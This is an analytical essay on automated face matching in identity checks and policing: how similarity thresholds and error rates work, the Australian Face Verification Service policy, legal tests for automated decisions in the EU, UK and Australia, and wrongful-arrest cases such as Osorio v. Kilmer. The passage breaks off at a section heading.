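# Human responsibility for identity decisions supported by automated face matching

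## What a face-match result says and who handles it

Automated face matching uses software to compare an image of a face with one or more stored photographs and measure how alike they are. Government agencies use it to confirm that someone applying online is the person named on a passport or driver licence. Police use it to look for wanted people in a crowd, or to suggest a name for an unknown face in a security-camera image. The software produces a number, a yes or no, or a list of faces. A person or an organisation then has to decide whether to open an account, stop a passer-by or investigate the person at the top of the list.

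Policies on face matching commonly contain three requirements: the software must assist existing identity checks without replacing them, its users must be trained to read its results, and the organisation that requested the match is responsible for the decision. The Attorney-General's Department's *Facial Verification Service (FVS) Access Policy*, which sets the terms on which Australian agencies may check a face against a government identity record, contains all three. These requirements leave open how much of the existing check must remain for the software to count as assistance, and what an operator (the person who submits a request, reads the result or compares the images) must be able to do. They also leave open who is responsible for a wrong decision when one organisation requested the match, another held the photograph and a third relayed the messages. Answering these questions requires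 some knowledge of what the software produces and how it goes wrong.

### From two images to a result

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Statement*, which the department has since replaced, the software converts each face into a template, a sequence of numbers that represents the face, and compares the templates rather than the photographs themselves. The comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the software finds the two images. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match or returns a candidate only when the score clears it.

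A man's new photograph might score 0.61 against his own ten-year-old passport picture. He matches if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.64. The second result is a missed match, a failure to link two images of the same person. A false match is a result that links images of two different people. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software or better photographs can reduce both kinds of error.

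The settings that British police forces publish show how much the choice of threshold matters. South Wales Police use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC with a threshold of 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. When the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's system for the Metropolitan Police in London, it found that false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, notes that the laboratory found no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at 0.6 or above, but that results differed between groups at lower settings. The Metropolitan Police had used 0.55 in ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. If the software of those years behaved like the version the laboratory tested, it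 would have performed worse for Black people than for white people. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses which errors to accept, and to some extent who will suffer them, before any operator sees a result.

### One record or ten million

In a one-to-one check, someone claims an identity and the software compares their face with the single record for that identity. A false match lets an impostor through, and a missed match turns away an honest applicant. In a one-to-many search, no one has claimed an identity. The software compares the face with every image in a database and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of images for a person to review. Some policies call this list a gallery. A false match in this kind of search puts a stranger's photograph in front of an investigator, and a missed match leaves the right person off the list. That person may also be absent from the list because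 the database has no image of them.

The number of comparisons makes a large difference to what a match is worth. Take a database of 10 million images and software that, at its chosen threshold, makes one false match per million comparisons. The expected number of false candidates in one search is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

On average, about ten strangers clear the threshold, whether or not the database holds the person in the image. If it does and the software finds him, his name is added to theirs. His image will often score highest, but when he is not in the database, a stranger's image scores highest and the list looks much the same. The correct result would then be an empty list, which is very unlikely. If the comparisons are independent, it happens about once in 22,000 searches.

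This is why a similarity score is not a probability of identity. The probability that a match is right depends on the software's error rates and also on how likely the two images were to show the same person before anyone compared them. Let p be that prior probability, t the chance that the software matches two images of the same person, and f the chance that it matches two strangers. Then

probability that a match is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

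This example uses a t of 1, for simplicity, and an f of one in a million. In the search, any given image has at best a one in 10 million prior chance of being the right one, so the formula gives a match a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being correct. If the right person is as likely to be missing from the database as to be in it, that chance drops to 1/21. With the same software and threshold, in a one-to-one check where 999 of every 1,000 applicants are honest, a match is wrong only about once in a billion. Two images could get the same score in both settings, so the score alone doesn't show how likely a match is to be wrong.

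The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption made to simplify the arithmetic, and it applies to random pairs of strangers. A twin, or an impostor who has chosen a lookalike's passport, is far more likely to be falsely matched. Some systems return a fixed number of top-ranked images instead of every image above a threshold. If each person has one image in the database, a list of twenty from such a system includes at least nineteen wrong people, however accurate the software is.

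People in the industry sometimes talk as though the match score were a probability. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, the president of the vendor Corsight AI describes police who want to see footage even when the algorithm is "only 90 percent sure" of the target. The algorithm cannot calculate that percentage by itself because it has no data on how likely the target was to be in the footage.

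Chris de Silva of NEC, a face-recognition vendor, told ZDNet that large watchlists produce many false positives and that real-time lists normally hold tens of thousands of people or fewer. The article, *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*, also reports that South Wales Police used a system with half a million custody images at the 2017 final in Cardiff, where it produced 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones. The force blamed poor photographs from outside agencies, an old algorithm and its own inexperience, so the size of the database was probably only part of the problem.

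### Counting errors in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared each passer-by's face with an alert list of people the force was looking for, so every scan was a small one-to-many search. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The incorrect alerts amount to 0.00065% of faces scanned, which is the figure the force gives, and 3.1% of alerts.

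Earlier counts from the trial show the same gap. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* covered the first week, and Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* relayed the force's figures for the first three months. The last row of the table adds Essex Police in England, whose software vendor cited an accuracy of 99.9997%. The percentages of alerts, and of faces in the first and last rows, are calculated from the reported counts.

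| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

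Both percentages are correct. For a passer-by wondering about the chance of a wrongful alert, the relevant figure is the share of faces, roughly one in 153,000 over the whole trial. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts, about one in 32, because the million-odd faces that triggered nothing are no longer relevant. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, urges police to publish both, along with the interventions that followed and any errors discovered later. That seems right, and it would take the force very little effort. The counts are small enough to warrant caution, though, since one more wrong alert would have raised the final share of alerts from 3.1% to 3.4%.

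A third denominator is the number of comparisons. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a false match rate, a term engineers normally use for errors per comparison. The alert list held around 4,000 people in the first week. If it stayed that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and its nine errors amount to about one per 600 million. At that rate, a search of 10 million images would return a false candidate about once in sixty searches, far fewer than the ten per search in the example above. Searches in general can't be expected to do this well, because the force used what it calls a conservative threshold, and an investigator with a blurred security-camera still may have to accept a much lower one to get any candidates.

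The force's results include no count of missed matches, meaning people on the list who walked past without an alert. Such a count is hard to get because nobody knows who they were. For example, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), a British government table, reports that over three days at the port of Holyhead, a system with one camera compared 2,038 faces with a list of 1,942 people at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. That may be because nobody on the list passed the camera, or because someone did but scored below the threshold.

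Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected to the Western Australian percentage on other grounds. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reported his argument that the true error rate will be known only after the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. But a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. In the same report, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest, but that officers questioned the person each time. Officers are supposed to check every alert before they act on it, yet the check did not prevent any of these nine conversations with innocent people. It may have stopped other wrong alerts, if the force left out of its count those that officers dismissed at the screen.

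### The route of a request

In the Western Australian trial, one police force held the photographs, ran the software and acted on the alerts. Australia's Face Verification Service (FVS), a one-to-one service for checking identity documents, divides that work among separate organisations. The requesting body submits a face image and uses the result. The data-holding body holds the stored photographs and usually runs the matching software. The Attorney-General's Department is the hub operator, which runs the system that relays requests and results between them. One object of the Identity Verification Services Act 2023 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) is to authorise the department to develop, operate and maintain the hubs.

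When the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2024), assessed the service, it found only one customer, the Australian Taxation Office, which used the service for the identity app myGovID.

1. The applicant consents to the check and supplies a face image and passport details.
2. The Taxation Office, as requesting body, sends these to the hub in encrypted form.
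3. The hub passes them to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the data-holding body for passports.
4. Software compares the new image and details with the passport record.
5. The result returns through the hub, and the Taxation Office decides what to do with it.

The result of a face match is usually a "yes" or a "no", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Privacy Statement*. A commercial supplier's technical guide, GBG's *data and biometrics verification*, likewise describes a passport check that returns match or mismatch and withholds the stored photograph. This is good for privacy, but a requesting body that receives only a "yes" cannot tell whether the score was well above the threshold or close to it.

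That exchange uses what the access policy calls the match function, in which the user submits a document number, a face image and biographic details such as a name and date of birth. The policy also lists a retrieve function and a search function. In the retrieve function, the user submits a document number and biographic details without a face image, and receives the stored photograph, the biographic details or both. The person at the desk then makes any comparison of faces. In the search function, the user submits a face image and biographic details without a document number. The policy limits the whole service to comparison with a specific record of the same individual, so even the search function is not a one-to-many search, and the name and other details presumably have to identify that record.

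One-to-many searches are done through a separate Face Identification Service, which agencies may use only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. The Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25* records no transactions in that service. The problem of searching ten million images therefore does not arise in the FVS, where the more common error is probably a missed match. One agency used the FVS 2,492,804 times in 2024–25, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026). If the software missed even 1% of genuine matches, a rate assumed here only to show the scale, about 25,000 honest applications would have failed.

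The department's earlier privacy statement listed mistyped details, errors in the original record and system outages as the causes of failed matches. It left out a cause specific to face matching, which is that two images of the same person can score too low to match. An applicant whose match failed could go back to the requesting organisation, which could offer another way to prove identity, ask for a second check or ask the issuer to examine its record.

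The division of roles is more complicated for driver licences because the hub operator also hosts the data that the software compares a face against. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *About our services*, the department stores the templates made from licence photographs in a central system it manages for the states and territories, while each road agency keeps control of its own images. So far the FVS covers licences from Western Australia only, but South Australia and Victoria have signed agreements to join, and the department expects to open the service to private companies later in 2026.

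The department calls this arrangement "double blind". As far as practicable, the document issuer does not learn who requested a check, and the department knows which parties took part but not what the request contained. The requesting agency knows the applicant and the purpose, but in an ordinary match it sees neither the stored photograph nor the score. No organisation involved sees the whole transaction, and the access policy makes the requesting agency responsible for the decision that follows.

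## The difference between assisting an identity check and replacing it

An Australian agency that wants to use the Face Verification Service must accept clause 3.12 of the Attorney-General's Department's access policy, which requires it to acknowledge that the service is there to "assist, but not replace" its existing processes for checking who people are. This is only an acknowledgement of the service's purpose, and the clause does not expressly forbid the agency to drop its existing checks. Clause 5.2 adds some force, because it makes agencies responsible for building business processes that implement the acknowledgement, and the department may suspend an agency's data sharing. But those processes are hard to build because the policy defines neither "assist" nor "replace".

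"Existing processes" can also be read in two ways, as the agency's procedures overall or as the checks made on each applicant. Suppose an agency still inspects documents at its counters but lets most applicants skip the counter by having their faces matched. The agency has kept its procedure, but the match has replaced it for most applicants. The clause's wording fits both readings, but the second is more useful because someone harmed by a wrong decision gains nothing from a check the agency carried out on somebody else.

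### Three tests

A usable definition needs three tests that the policy lacks. The continuation test is whether the agency still gives this applicant the check it relied on before it had the software. The departure test is whether the outcome can differ from the match result and sometimes does. The fallback test is whether a person the system fails to match has another way to prove who they are. The match may fail because the person scored too low, has no photograph on record or declined to take part.

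Face matching software assists an identity check if the earlier check is still in place, staff would sometimes depart from the software's result, and people who aren't matched have another way to get the service. If the earlier check has gone, or if nobody would ever depart from the result, the software has replaced the check, whatever the agency calls the arrangement. If there is also no fallback, people can't get the service without a match.

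The continuation test needs care because an agency that keeps its earlier check can either require applicants to pass both checks or accept anyone who passes either. Suppose the software fails 1% of honest applicants and passes 0.1% of impostors, while document inspection fails 2% of honest applicants and passes 5% of impostors. These rates are invented, and the last two rows of the table assume that the checks err independently.

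| Rule | Honest applicants refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Documents alone | 2% | 5% |
| Pass both | 2.98% | 0.005% |
| Pass either | 0.02% | 5.1% |

An agency that requires people to pass both checks keeps out nearly every impostor but turns away about three honest people in a hundred, more than it did before it had the software. An agency that accepts a pass on either check almost never refuses an honest person but admits slightly more impostors than it did with documents alone. Both agencies could truthfully say they had kept their existing procedure. The assumption that the clerk and the software make errors independently is also optimistic, because an impostor who steals the passport of someone who looks like him is more likely to fool both.

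### A payment after a bushfire

During the 2019–20 summer bushfires, Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare and disaster relief, tried the Face Verification Service in twelve centres in New South Wales and Victoria. The Department of Home Affairs describes the pilot in the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*. Staff asked each customer for consent, took a picture with a small camera attached to the officer's monitor and compared it with government records. More than 700 people confirmed their identity this way.

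One of them was a man in his nineties who had left home without any documents, expecting to return. The fire destroyed his house and everything in it. Services Australia used the match to verify his identity and granted him an emergency payment on the spot.

The payment fails the continuation test because the earlier check was an inspection of documents, and his had burned. There was some evidence besides the face match. Every request must include biographic details, so he or the agency must have supplied them. An officer also met him in person, which makes it difficult to hold up a photograph of somebody else to the camera. But a neighbour of about the same age might have known those details, so the match was the main evidence of his identity.

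There is little evidence on the departure test. An officer could presumably have refused to pay a man who matched but could not say where he lived. But the 700 are all successes, and the department gives no number for such refusals or for customers whom the software failed to match.

The fallback was to come back later with documents. This was slow but workable for evacuees who had left their passports in a house they would return to, but nearly useless for this man, who would first have had to replace his documents. Fewer than 5% of the people staff asked declined to use the technology, and they presumably took the ordinary route.

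So this was replacement, and it is difficult to say that the agency should have done anything else. If the match was wrong, the government lost one relief payment. If staff had insisted on documents, a man of over ninety would have had neither a home nor money. A strict reading of clause 3.12 would put the pilot's best result on the wrong side of the rule. (The current policy may not have applied in early 2020, so the case tests the rule and is no accusation against the agency.)

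A second story from the pilot suggests a compromise, which is to postpone the document check instead of replacing it. A 91-year-old woman came to a centre while her husband, who did not have his walker with him, waited in the car. Both had current passports but had not brought them. Staff matched her face at the desk and his in the car. An officer could have paid them at once and asked to see the passports a month later. The department counts the avoided return visit as one of the pilot's benefits, so it seems that nobody asked to see the passports afterwards.

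### An online check with no operator

Only a "Nominated User" may submit queries to the service, but clause 3.13 allows an information technology system to be one if the agency's operations give it a reasonable need for access. Under clause 2.7, the department expected most queries to come directly from the computer systems of agencies that issue identity documents.

The volume of requests shows why an agency would want this. One agency made 2.5 million in 2024–25, or about 6,800 a day. If an employee spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 83,000 hours a year, which is the work of about fifty full-time staff. A large agency could afford that. The greater difficulty is that the staff would see only a "yes" or a "no", so they could do no more than pass the answer along. A government agency could retrieve the stored photographs for its staff to compare, but then fifty people would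 spend their days looking at other people's passport pictures, which would intrude on those people's privacy.

Whether such a check passes the continuation test depends on what it is compared with. Before face matching, agencies could already use the Document Verification Service to compare the name, date of birth and document number that a person typed with government records. Anyone holding a stolen passport could pass that check. The face match adds to it, so in this comparison the software assists. Compared with a visit to a counter, however, the same online process replaces the clerk. An agency that builds a new service around the face match has no earlier check to preserve, so the sensible comparison is with whatever the agency accepts from a person who does not use the software. If it accepts nothing else, there is no check for the software to assist.

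The departure test also gives a limited answer. A program can depart from the match only if its designers included another condition, such as a fraud warning on the passport. It can't detect that an applicant seems confused or that somebody behind her is telling her what to type.

That leaves the fallback to protect the applicant. The Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) describes several protections, including requirements that an agency obtain the person's consent before a check and explain the consequences of refusing. Its figures also indicate how many people need another route. About 50% of Australians have a passport and about 80% have a driver licence. Before the service could use licences, only passport holders could set up the "strong" myGovID that some tax and welfare services require, because the other half of the population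 had no record to match against.

In the same memorandum, the government justified the document and face services partly by saying that "there is no alternative national system to securely verify identity" for people using services online. That is hard to reconcile with clause 3.12. A local alternative may exist, such as an office with a counter, but a person who lives four hours from that office would be right to doubt that the online system only assists the check made there.

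Private companies will face the same problem when they join. *Identification Verification Services*, a notice about the document service from the energy retailer Ergon, says that if customers prefer not to share their details, the company might be unable to complete some requests but will try to find another way "where possible". Customers cannot tell from this whether another way exists or what they would lose by refusing.

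### An officer who approves every match

Imagine an officer at a licensing counter who sees the applicant, the passport and the match result, and who has approved each of the last 1,000 people the software matched. It is tempting to conclude that the software is making the decisions. The record alone does not support that. Suppose one match in 10,000 is wrong and a careful officer would catch half of the wrong ones. The probability that this careful officer approves 1,000 matches in a row is

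(1 − 0.5 × 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 95%.

A careful officer and one who never looks up would usually leave identical records. The record is more informative where wrong matches are common. At the Western Australian trial's rate of about one wrong alert in 32, an officer who caught half of the errors would accept 300 alerts in a row less than 1% of the time. (The catch rate of one half is an assumption, and reviewers' real error rates are a separate matter.)

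Failed matches are better evidence of whether officers still make the decisions. If the software fails to match 1% of honest applicants, an officer who sees 1,000 of them will meet about ten failures. In each case, the officer can compare the face with the passport and overrule the software. One officer who has never done so may have good reasons, but if nobody in an office ever does, the officers there have probably stopped deciding. The agency could also put known mismatches into its officers' work without warning and count how many they stop. This would take some effort to arrange, but it would measure what officers do when the software is wrong, which is what the departure test is about.

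The continuation test can mislead here because an officer who opens the passport, glances at it and hands it back appears to any auditor to have carried out the earlier check. But the counter has a better fallback than the website because the officer can accept other evidence at once, if the agency's rules allow it.

### When a decision counts as automated in law

Clause 3.12 governs access to one service. Privacy laws make a similar distinction for decisions in general, but they differ on where the boundary lies.

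Article 22(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee press the last button. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to meet their payment commitments, and banks used the score to decide on loans. GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules* reproduces the question from a court in Wiesbaden, which asked whether producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly"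 on it.

The Court held that the score was itself a decision. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the judges noted that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They reasoned, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that with three parties involved, organisations could get round Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's act as the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. There are exceptions, including explicit consent.

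A face-matching service that splits the work between agencies is much like SCHUFA and the bank, because one body runs the software and another makes the decision without seeing much of how the software reached its result. If a "no" leads to refusal in almost all cases, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the "no" is already a decision, even when an employee signs the letter. But the judgment was about predicting how people would behave, and a court might treat a comparison of two photographs differently. The match may also not count as a decision if a "no" only sends the applicant to a counter where clerks accept many of the people who arrive, since it would then be hard to argue that the agency draws strongly on the result.

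Britain had the same article until section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the Act largely lifts the old prohibition but keeps it for significant decisions based even partly on special categories of personal data. Those categories include biometric data used to identify someone, so the relaxation changes little for face matching.

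An organisation in Britain that wants software to take a significant decision from a face match can obtain the person's explicit consent. That consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision, so it is not sufficient if the decision also uses a fraud check the applicant never agreed to. Alternatively, the organisation can show that the processing serves a substantial public interest and that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. In both cases it must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

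Parliament did not define "meaningful". The Act requires anyone judging the matter to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, but this is little help with face matching because comparing two photographs involves little if any profiling. Ministers may settle particular cases by regulation. The same section omits the word "meaningful" from its rule for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every match has such an opportunity, so his decisions would count as human under that rule even if he never looked at a face. Under the general rule, an opportunity he never uses is probably not enough.

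For the police, the section covers decisions with adverse effects. Explicit consent or legal authority can permit an automated decision based on sensitive data. The British government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes an exemption from the safeguards for reasons such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry. A force that uses the exemption must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. If officers have already detained someone, a later review is a poor substitute for one beforehand. What else must support a match before an arrest is a separate legal matter.

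From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act 1988 requires federal agencies and most larger companies to disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. According to Mondaq's *It's Time To Be More Transparent*, which quotes the provisions, the policy must distinguish the kinds of decision that programs make alone from the kinds they contribute to. An agency will therefore have to state publicly whether it thinks its face matching makes decisions alone or contributes to them, which is roughly the distinction between replacing an identity check and assisting one. The duty does not cover state and territory authorities,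 including the police in Western Australia and the agencies that issue driver licences.

The OAIC announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Law firms' summaries suggest a broad reading. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), a program can be "substantially" related to a decision when its output is a key factor for the person deciding. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) adds that the duty generally covers machine-learning outputs in significant decisions, unless people exercise extensive oversight and control. The duty would cover the officer at the licensing counter if he worked for a federal agency. It would also cover a match against a ten-year-old passport photograph, since Gilbert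 + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that it applies to new decisions even when the organisation collected the information earlier.

An identity check is not always a significant decision. In the OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for shops and other premises, the regulator explains that the effect must be more than trivial and gives limits on access to essential goods and services as an example. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) lists emergency support among the relevant subjects and notes that an effect trivial for others may be significant for a vulnerable person. A decision about an emergency payment to an elderly man who has lost his home would surely be significant.

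The duty does not require agencies to show evidence, and it gives the applicant no right to another check. An agency can write that staff make the final decision and omit that they have never disagreed with the software. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the regulator reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed doing so. Two of the four were the Taxation Office and Services Australia, the agencies behind myGovID and the bushfire payments, so those two start from a better position than most.

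### When replacement is reasonable

The case for letting a face match replace an older check is strongest in one-to-one checks where a mistake does little harm. A face match is faster, as the bushfire pilot showed, and it helps people who have no documents to hand or cannot easily get to a counter. The same software applies the same threshold to every applicant, while one clerk may be stricter than another. It may also stop frauds that the old check lets through. In the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of a committee report on the 2023 bills, the Australian Banking Association supports the services as a secure way for banks to compare customers with passport and licence records. Home Affairs, in its account for the Biometrics Institute, cites an estimate that identity crime costs Australia A$3.1 billion a year. Neither source shows how much of that loss face matching would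 prevent, but if the software catches more impostors than a clerk does, keeping the clerk's check out of habit would let more fraud through.

Consistency also means that errors repeat. If one clerk wrongly turns someone away, another may accept him the next day, but a person whose face has changed since her passport photograph will probably fail automated matching at every agency that compares her with the same record. Fraud can persist too. A man who obtained a passport with his own photograph under another person's name will match it for as long as it is valid. An officer inspecting only that passport would also miss the fraud, but one who asks for several documents has more chances to notice.

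Replacement also tends to weaken the staffed counter that serves as its fallback. As fewer people use the counter, it costs more per visitor and the agency has a reason to close it. The people who still need it are those the software cannot match and those with no passport or licence, and they are seldom the easiest to serve. The bushfire stories cited in favour of face matching come from the department that promoted the service, and they include nobody the software failed to match.

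On balance, a ban on replacing identity checks with face matching seems too strict, and clause 3.12 would be more useful if it set conditions for replacement. A wrong "yes" should cause only a small loss that can be reversed. A person who gets a "no" should have another route that does not depend on the thing they lack and does not take weeks when the match takes seconds. The agency should count the people who fail and find out what happened to them. The bushfire payment meets the condition about loss. It would have met the fallback condition if, when a man's match failed, staff could have paid him on, say, the word of a doctor who knew him.

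Creating a digital identity qualifies less clearly, even though it is also a one-to-one check and takes only a few minutes. A false match could give an impostor a credential that works for tax and welfare services for years. An agency may still decide to automate the check because false matches should be rare at a conservative threshold, but it should not call the risk low just because each transaction is small.

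If an officer approves every match but sees nothing that could make him disagree, his approval only makes the decision look more human than it is. His employer might do better to take him off successful matches. He would be more useful dealing with applicants the system fails to match, with the authority to accept other evidence of identity.

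## What else must support a match before an arrest

Police who trust a wrong match may jail an innocent person, so they need more support for a match before acting on it than a benefits office that risks paying the wrong person. Police policies often call a match an investigative lead, meaning that it suggests whom to investigate but does not establish identity. It is harder to specify what else police need before making an arrest.

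### Leads, evidence and grounds for arrest

Suppose someone steals a laptop from an office, and a face search using the security-camera image puts a man called Martin at the top of the candidate list. Martin is now a lead. If the building's sign-in records show that he visited that afternoon, the police have evidence of identity, because a stranger whose face happened to score well would be unlikely to appear in those records. Whether there are legal grounds for arrest depends on everything the police know, including facts in Martin's favour. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause, which roughly means facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that this person committed a crime. If Martin's employer then shows that he spent the whole day in another city, the similarity score stays the same, but the police no longer have grounds to arrest him.

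The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Face Identification Service (FIS) Access Policy* (2018) barred agencies, under the heading "Non-evidentiary system", from treating results as the "sole basis" for establishing someone's identity for evidentiary purposes. Agencies had to confirm the results "through other channels or processes". At the time, the government intended the one-to-many service for police work on a wide range of serious offences. The service is now open only to agencies protecting assumed identities, so the clause is mainly of historical interest.

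Its wording left two gaps that a modern rule should close. First, an arrest is arguably not an "evidentiary purpose", since police arrest people well before anyone offers evidence in court. Second, a photo line-up is a "process", so an agency could have complied by running one, even though a line-up held after a match adds very little. Another clause made the requesting agency responsible for reviewing the returned images, normally 20 at most, "to resolve the identity" of the person. That phrase sounds more like establishing who the person is than following a lead.

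### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

An American judge addressed this question directly in November 2026. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because his Texas driving licence looked fake, and he left. According to the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, the bank's cameras recorded an unobstructed view of his face.

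A few weeks later Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police confirmed that the licence was false. He ran a still from the footage through facial recognition software, which linked it to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile in another name. For reasons that remain unclear, Kilmer decided that the profile was also Osorio's. In the images filed with the court, Osorio and the man at the bank are both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, features, haircuts and complexions differ.

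Kilmer then signed the criminal complaint that supported the arrest warrant. In it he stated that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. He did not tell the court that the tool was facial recognition. Under his department's policy, facial recognition results were guidance and could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

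Officers arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky. He got out on bail on 24 January, and a grand jury indicted him in March. On 7 May prosecutors dropped the charges for good because he had shown he was working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, but that is the year of the bank incident.)

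Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling on the written claims before either side produces evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, denied the request on 6 November 2026.

A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim for false arrest, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the court to get it and the rest of his statement falls short of probable cause. Meredith found that only the reference to investigative tools and the matching photographs connected Osorio with the bank, while the rest of the complaint described the crime. As ID Tech reports, he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and saw "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained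 how he arrived at Osorio's name. The department's policy mattered because it had warned Kilmer that he could not rely on the software alone.

Kilmer cited *Snyder v. United States*, in which the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that a mere failure to check information does not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith found that *Snyder* did not help Kilmer because nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a court, and the unchecked information came from an FBI file. Meredith considered failing to check the FBI's work materially different from doing nothing to corroborate AI output. The malicious prosecution claim survived on similar reasoning, since an officer who supplies deliberate or reckless falsehoods to support a charge takes part in the decision to bring it.

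Judge Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, a defence that spares officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Kilmer argued that Osorio had cited no case declaring it unconstitutional to base probable cause on facial recognition alone. Meredith found the relevant principles in two older decisions. *Rieves v. Town of Smyrna* bars officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence, and *Tlapanco v. Elges* protects people from arrests obtained through recklessly false statements. He added that the violation was obvious enough to need no precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then tells a court that his investigative tools have identified a bank robber.

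Meredith conceded that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, and the difference is enormous. The toy's answer carries no information. In the search of 10 million images described earlier, a match raised a person's chance of being the right one from one in 10 million to about 9%. But that still leaves a 91% chance of having the wrong man, which is no basis for an arrest. The judge's conclusion therefore holds, even though his analogy is poor.

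The ruling's reach is less certain. At this stage Meredith had to take Osorio's allegations as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the judge said Kilmer might still obtain immunity if the evidence reveals additional facts. Other federal trial judges are free to disagree with the ruling.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how such a claim can later fail. Detroit police arrested her over a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail before they admitted they had the wrong woman. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*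 states flatly that the law forbids treating an uncorroborated match as probable cause. *Osorio* supports that view, but the case law is recent and a higher court could still narrow it.

### The removal test

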